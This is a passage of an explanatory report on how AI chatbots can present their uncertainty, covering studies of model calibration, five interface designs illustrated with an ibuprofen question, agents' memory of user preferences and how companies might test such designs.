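In such an experiment, the AI's answers should mostly be right. In earlier studies, the answers were wrong half the time in the medical experiment, a quarter of the time in the meal replacement task and nearly always in the film questions, whereas Gajos and Mamykina's simulated AI never made a mistake. People soon become suspicious if they see many errors, but they have no reason to read a warning if they see none. If about one answer in ten were wrong, participants could develop the trusting habits that chatbot users probably have. The researchers would also need to calibrate the percentages beforehand on other questions.

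Researchers could create a need for the detail by assigning the stakes at random. Suppose participants can pay 10 cents to have an answer checked before they act on it, and acting on a wrong answer costs some participants 20 cents and others a dollar. If an answer has a 15% chance of being wrong, leaving it unchecked costs the first group 3 cents on average and the second 15, so only the second group should pay. The researchers would then know who needs the percentage for each question, and could see whether those people open the link more often.

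The study should not require participants to open the link or make opening it the focus of the task, so it should have no training video or minimum number of clicks. The researchers should measure numeracy, need for cognition and confidence before participants see an answer. They should also keep careless participants in the analysis where possible, since many of them may be people who don't open the link. The main result should be how much money participants' decisions cost them on average, along with how sure they were, rather than how often they agreed with the AI or how much they liked it.

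Suppose 10% of people in such an experiment open the link, and each person makes one decision, which is right about half the time. To estimate the gain for people who don't open the link to within 5 percentage points, the researchers would need about 950 people in each group, or 2,850 in all, which is fewer than Marcoccia and colleagues tested. Estimating the gain just as precisely for people who do open it would take about 77,000 people per group, which is realistic only for a company testing its own product.

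People who know they are in a study might be curious enough to open the link more often, which would leave fewer non-openers to study. If 60% of participants opened it, the researchers would need about 4,800 participants per group to learn about non-openers with the same precision. The non-openers might also differ from the much larger number of people who ignore such links at home.

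## Design options for AI interfaces

Companies that run chatbots have to choose a design before anyone has done that experiment. They have at least five options. The table shows how a chatbot might answer "Can I take ibuprofen with blood pressure tablets?" under each one. The wording and the 85% are invented, and none of it is medical advice.

| Design | What the user sees |
|---|---|
| Short statement in the answer | "Probably yes (about 85% likely to be right). An occasional dose is fine for most people." |
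| Both by default | "Yes, an occasional dose is fine for most people." Underneath: "About 85% likely to be right. The main doubt is which tablets you take. Ibuprofen can weaken some and strain the kidneys in combination with others. A pharmacist can check yours." |
| Detail behind a click | "Yes, an occasional dose is fine for most people." Underneath: a link, "How sure is this?", which opens the same detail |
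| Detail added automatically | The answer and the full detail, because the question is medical. At the same 85%, a question about boiling eggs would get only the answer and the link. |
| Required step | "The answer is about 85% likely to be right, depending on your tablets. Choose yours from this list to continue." |

### Can users trust the percentage?

All five designs could mislead people if answers labeled "85%" are right much more or less often than that. Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, gave six models 2,000 medical exam questions, 100 from each of 20 specialties, and had each model rate its certainty from 0 to 100. They grouped the answers by stated confidence and compared each group's confidence with its share of right answers. The gap averaged about 6 percentage points for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet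 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5, 9 for Google's Gemini 2.5 and 13 for OpenAI's older GPT-4o.

The gap also varied by subject, averaging 4 points across the six models for questions about skin and 14 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were consistently overconfident. With 100 questions per specialty, even a perfectly calibrated model would show a gap of a few points by chance, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap of 14. A company that checked only its overall average could miss a subject in which its percentages are badly wrong.

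Good calibration isn't enough either. A model that is right on 90% of questions and always reports 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its percentages don't help users decide which answers to check. Some older models' confidence scores barely differed between right and wrong answers. *Performance of the Large Language Models* found that GPT-4o gave a high confidence score to 165 of its 166 right answers on a Chinese nursing exam and to 67 of its 71 wrong ones.

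At least one newer model has the same problem. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, asked models from six companies 41 questions about invented financial documents, three times each. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol had only the relevant documents to search, it stated at least 90% confidence in all 123 answers. Its stated confidence averaged 98.5%, but only 83% of the answers were right. Anthropic's Fable 5 gave a wider range of confidence levels. When it stated 90% or more, its confidence averaged 94.5% and 95% of its answers were right. The grading program marked some right answers wrong because of how the models had written them, so GPT-5.6-sol was probably less overconfident than these figures suggest.

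A company can correct a model's stated confidence by comparing it with how often the model's answers are right. For GPT-5.6-sol on these questions, that would mean replacing nearly every 98% with about 83%. The new figure would be accurate on average, but it would be the same for almost every answer.

Stated confidence can help people choose what to check even when the exact numbers are unreliable. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra chose open mathematical problems that it rated itself at least 50% likely to solve, then attempted 87 of them. When one solved and one unsolved problem are picked at random, the model had given the solved one the higher chance about 71% of the time, compared with 50% if its estimates were random.

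Newer models aren't always better at stating their uncertainty. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) scored 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions using the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower is better, and the score depends on accuracy as well as calibration. Five of the models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing among four options and always stating 25%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access, but Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest models in the test, scored 0.367. Opus 4.6 tended to be underconfident, so its percentages might lead people to check answers they could have trusted.

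The ibuprofen question is especially awkward because the user hasn't named the tablets. *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 500 medical questions. On the ordinary versions, GPT-5 was right a little over 80% of the time and slightly underconfident. When the researchers replaced the right option with "insufficient information", some models kept choosing wrong options with high confidence. This suggests that a model can report high confidence without having the information it needs to answer, although a missing option isn't the same as a missing fact about a patient.

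### A short statement in the answer

Putting "about 85% likely to be right" inside the answer adds a second or two of reading and requires no click. It also follows weather researchers' advice to keep words and numbers together, and gives most patients at least part of what they say they want.

Companies may worry that users will trust them less if they admit doubt, but in the road-salting game, seeing a probability made people trust the forecasts more. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), specialist users were less confident in their decisions when a forecast included its uncertainty. But they didn't rate their experience of the tool significantly lower, and their confidence was not significantly related to how well they did. If users were too sure to begin with, stating the uncertainty is also meant to lower their confidence somewhat.

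A more serious problem is that people may become warier of every answer without getting better at telling which ones are wrong. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* describes earlier research in which hedging made people accept fewer answers but did not make their decisions more accurate. In another study it describes, people relied more on recommendations with high confidence scores, but their decisions didn't improve, because they struggled with the same cases as the AI. Someone who has no idea whether ibuprofen is safe for them has the same problem when the AI is unsure. The uncertainty statement would be more useful if it also identified who could check the answer.

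The short statement may also fail to help people who have a lot to lose but consider 15% a small risk, like the students who left icy roads unsalted. It states the chance of error but not whether that chance is high enough to act on.

### Full detail, shown or one click away

Showing the full detail under every answer reaches people who would never open a link, which is why Yang and colleagues recommend showing both kinds of forecast by default. It also gives everyone more to read. Liao and Varshney (2022), in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, warn that disclosing everything about how an AI system works can overwhelm people, and that the right explanation depends on what they know and what they are trying to do. Letting users pick their own format may not solve this, since some patients preferred formats they understood poorly.

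People who want short answers tend to ask for interfaces that show more detail on request. In the interviews by Mei and colleagues, one participant suggested putting a small link beside a doubtful sentence. Another wanted confidence hidden until they asked for it, because they did not need to inspect every sentence. The researchers then built U-Lens, a system that highlights doubtful passages in a long AI answer and lists them with the most doubtful first. Clicking on a passage opens a card explaining what might be wrong and how to check it. Users can adjust how doubtful a passage must be to appear on the list and how detailed the cards are.

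Mei and colleagues tested U-Lens on 18 regular users of language models, aged 22 on average. Each participant used U-Lens on one text and a simpler display on another. The simpler display labeled the support for every sentence as low, medium or high. Participants had to check five passages before handing the text to an imaginary teammate.

| | Labels on every sentence | U-Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the whole task | 29 minutes | 22 minutes |
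| Checks spent on passages without errors, out of five | 1.75 | 0.13 |
| Right judgments about the passages checked | 62.5% | 72.5% |
| Mental demand (1–7) | 5.6 | 3.9 |

The difference in correct judgments could easily be due to chance, but the other differences were statistically significant. (The averages for checks and judgments are impossible with 18 people but possible with 16, so two people's records may be missing.) U-Lens seems to have helped people find passages worth checking more than it helped them judge those passages.

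This is good evidence for putting the biggest doubts first, but weaker evidence for putting them behind a click. Both displays marked doubtful text from the start, and participants couldn't finish without checking something, so the study can't show how U-Lens would affect people who skip optional detail. Even among these participants, eight of the 18 complained that the explanations were too long or repetitive.

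A link suits users who want a short answer, but if it only reads "How sure is this?", users who don't click it learn nothing about the uncertainty. A company could put the most important information in the label, such as "85% sure, depends on your tablets". This label would be nearly as short, and users who didn't click would still learn the probability and the main reason for doubt. Privacy researchers reached a similar conclusion about layered notices.

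### Adding detail automatically

An interface could keep most answers short and add detail when an answer is doubtful or a mistake would be serious. Users wouldn't have to recognize risky questions themselves, which they may fail to do. In one of the film-question experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, people who could ask the AI were about as confident with money at stake (74 out of 100) as without it (76).

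This design depends heavily on how the model uses its confidence scale. Suppose the system adds the detail whenever the model's stated confidence is below 90%. The next table applies that rule to the answers Sánchez collected, both when the models had only the relevant documents and when they had to search the whole collection. It leaves out a few answers without a stated confidence.

| Model | Documents | Answers with detail | Wrong answers with detail | Right answers with detail |
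|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Relevant only | 26 of 123 | 8 of 13 | 18 of 110 |
| Fable 5 | Whole collection | 37 of 118 | 14 of 23 | 23 of 95 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | Relevant only | 0 of 123 | 0 of 21 | 0 of 102 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | Whole collection | 5 of 123 | 4 of 26 | 1 of 97 |

With Fable 5, adding detail to about a quarter of the answers would have covered about 60% of the errors. With GPT-5.6-sol, the same rule would have covered only four of 47 errors. A company could raise the cutoff, but as Boie and colleagues note, catching more errors also delays more right answers, and no single cutoff is best for every use.

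Some errors would get through even with Fable 5, because about 8% of its answers without the detail were wrong. People may take the lack of a warning as a sign that an answer is safe. One U-Lens participant said of an error in an unmarked sentence, "there is no way I would verify that sentence". The link should therefore stay under every answer, including those the system rates as reliable.

Judging a user's stakes is harder than measuring the doubt about an answer. Following the cost-loss rule, a company could set a lower cutoff for doubt in answers about medicine, money and law than in answers about recipes. But the subject is only a rough guide to what a particular user has at stake.

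A very low cutoff would also put a warning on almost every medical answer, and people might stop reading it. U-Lens participants complained that the simpler display marked too many sentences, leaving them to work out where to look. They spent only about half an hour with it, too little time to show whether people get used to a warning over weeks or months. A warning that states the specific doubt, such as which tablets someone takes, changes from one question to the next, so it may hold attention longer than a fixed notice.

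### Requiring a step first

Everyone who keeps using an interface must complete a step if it is required to get the answer. Such steps reduced overreliance in the meal experiment, and explanations seem less dependable. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reviews five studies with 731 people in which explanations helped only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task alone. But *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that people often find the most effective required steps frustrating or cumbersome. People who enjoy thinking may also benefit more from these steps.

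A badly chosen step can make decisions worse. Zikmund-Fisher, Dickson and Witteman (2011), in *Cool but Counterproductive*, asked 3,354 American adults to imagine having thyroid cancer and to choose between two equally effective treatments. Everyone saw the risks of two side effects as percentages. Half also saw finished pictograms. The other half saw blank ones and had to fill in at least the first on each page, by clicking or dragging, to continue. The researchers hoped people would think harder about risks they had drawn themselves.

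In one version of the scenario, one treatment was clearly better. It caused fatigue in 11% of patients, compared with 12% for the other treatment, and mouth and throat problems in 15%, compared with 21%. The table's first two rows cover all versions, and the last two cover only this one.

| | Finished pictograms | Pictograms to fill in |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped out on the pictogram pages | 3.5% | 23.1% |
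| Median time on those pages | 52 seconds | 155 seconds |
| Chose the better treatment, among people who answered | 73.8% | 61.6% |
| Chose the better treatment, among everyone assigned | 64.0% | 41.9% |

People who had to fill in the pictograms made worse choices, even though the participants who would have struggled most may already have dropped out. Of those who filled in all four accurately, 67.5% chose the better treatment, which was no improvement on looking at finished pictograms. More numerate people generally made better choices, but the researchers found no sign that the harm from the task depended on numeracy.

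Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues suspect that working out how to use the graphs distracted people from what the graphs meant. They tested only one task, without first checking that people found it easy to use, and real patients would probably have tried harder. Other interactive graphics have done better. In a game by Ancker and colleagues, people clicked on squares until they found one that stood for a harmful event, and those with high and low numeracy then perceived the risk more similarly.

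The pictogram task made people copy numbers that were on the screen. Asking which tablets someone takes is more promising, because the user's reply can change the system's answer. The system could replace the general 85% with a figure for that combination of drugs, or tell the user not to take ibuprofen at all. The list of tablets would need an "I don't know" option that leads to advice on who to ask, or people might pick any tablet just to get past the question.

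A chatbot can withhold its answer until the user completes a required step, but even if the step is a good one, a user who gives up on it may take a tablet they already have or ask a different chatbot. The step makes more sense for an AI agent that carries out the action, such as ordering the ibuprofen, because the agent can wait for the user's reply before acting.

### When an assistant remembers a preference

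Any of these designs could let users switch off the detail. AI agents may soon do this for them without a settings menu, by remembering how each person likes to be helped. *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents can infer such preferences from users' reactions over 99 sessions spread across four simulated months. The test covered 14 preferences, including whether to show or hide uncertainty, and each could differ between work and personal life.

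The agents were not very good at choosing the preferred setting. With no memory, they chose it 49.6% of the time, compared with 45.2% for random choice. Three memory systems that searched past conversations did no better. A fourth, which kept a running file of notes, reached 59.2%.

The agents' notes also led them to apply preferences where they didn't belong. When a user wanted different things at work and in personal life, agents with the notes file got both right only 14% of the time, compared with 22% for agents with no memory. In 27% of these cases, the agents with notes carried the preference from one context into the other. They did better when a preference changed over time, but were right both before and after the change only 25% of the time.

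The users were simulations based on television characters, so these results show what agents get wrong rather than what real people want. The study also compared work with personal life, not trivial questions with dangerous ones, but the same mistake could easily happen with uncertainty. If someone complains about a percentage under a pancake recipe, an agent might note "hide uncertainty" and follow that note months later when answering the question about ibuprofen.

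There is a good case for respecting a user's request for shorter answers anyway. A company that overrides it whenever it considers a subject important is treating an adult's choice as a suggestion. Someone who has thought about it may prefer a plain medical answer and a call to the pharmacist. But someone who asked for shorter answers when complaining about a recipe hasn't made that choice. They agreed to miss a detail that hardly mattered, and may not have imagined that the request would also apply to questions about their medication.

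A remembered preference should therefore carry over to questions with similar stakes, and the agent should ask before extending it to more serious ones. The first time the user asks about medication, the agent could show the short version, "85% likely to be right, depends on your tablets", and ask whether to hide this for health questions too. If the user says yes, the agent should hide it but keep the link. This adds one question, but respects people who want short answers more than repeated warnings would. Mei and colleagues similarly recommend more support for high-stakes uses such as healthcare and lighter, optional support for casual ones.

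### Testing a design

A company should first check its percentages against answers that experts have graded, separately for each subject. It can then run the three-group experiment on its own users, with extra groups for any other designs it is considering. The test should include questions with known answers, including some questions the AI gets wrong, and ask people what they would do. Taking a dangerous tablet and needlessly avoiding a safe one both count as errors.

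To find out which users a link leaves misinformed, the company needs to compare errors separately by stakes and by scores on a short numeracy test. The table shows invented results for two of the designs. The last column applies Gaines and Kuklinski's formula for users who don't open the link.

| Users | Open the link | Errors with the link | Errors with the detail shown | Errors prevented per 100 non-openers |
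|---|---|---|---|---|
| High stakes, high numeracy | 20% | 10% | 8% | 2.5 |
| High stakes, low numeracy | 5% | 16% | 10% | 6.3 |
| Low stakes, high numeracy | 10% | 12% | 12% | 0 |
| Low stakes, low numeracy | 3% | 14% | 15% | −1.0 |

The errors show that less numerate people lose the most by not seeing the detail when the stakes are high, although their click rates alone would suggest that they have little interest in it. These results would favor adding the detail automatically for high-stakes questions and leaving it behind a link for the rest. The company would need roughly 2,500 people per row for each design, or 20,000 in all, to estimate each figure in the last column to within about 2 points. At that precision, the −1.0 could be due to chance.

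The analysis should count people who leave partway through. Leaving them out made the harm in the pictogram experiment look about half as large. A chatbot company could follow up with people who leave to ask what they decided, since giving up on an answer is not always a mistake.

Click rates and satisfaction are still worth recording. Very few clicks may mean that people haven't noticed the link, and a design can't protect users who find it so annoying that they leave. The test should run for at least several weeks so that the company can compare errors and clicks in the first and last weeks and see whether people start to ignore the warnings. The company should also repeat the calibration check whenever it changes the model, because a stated confidence of 85% may correspond to a different accuracy in the new one.
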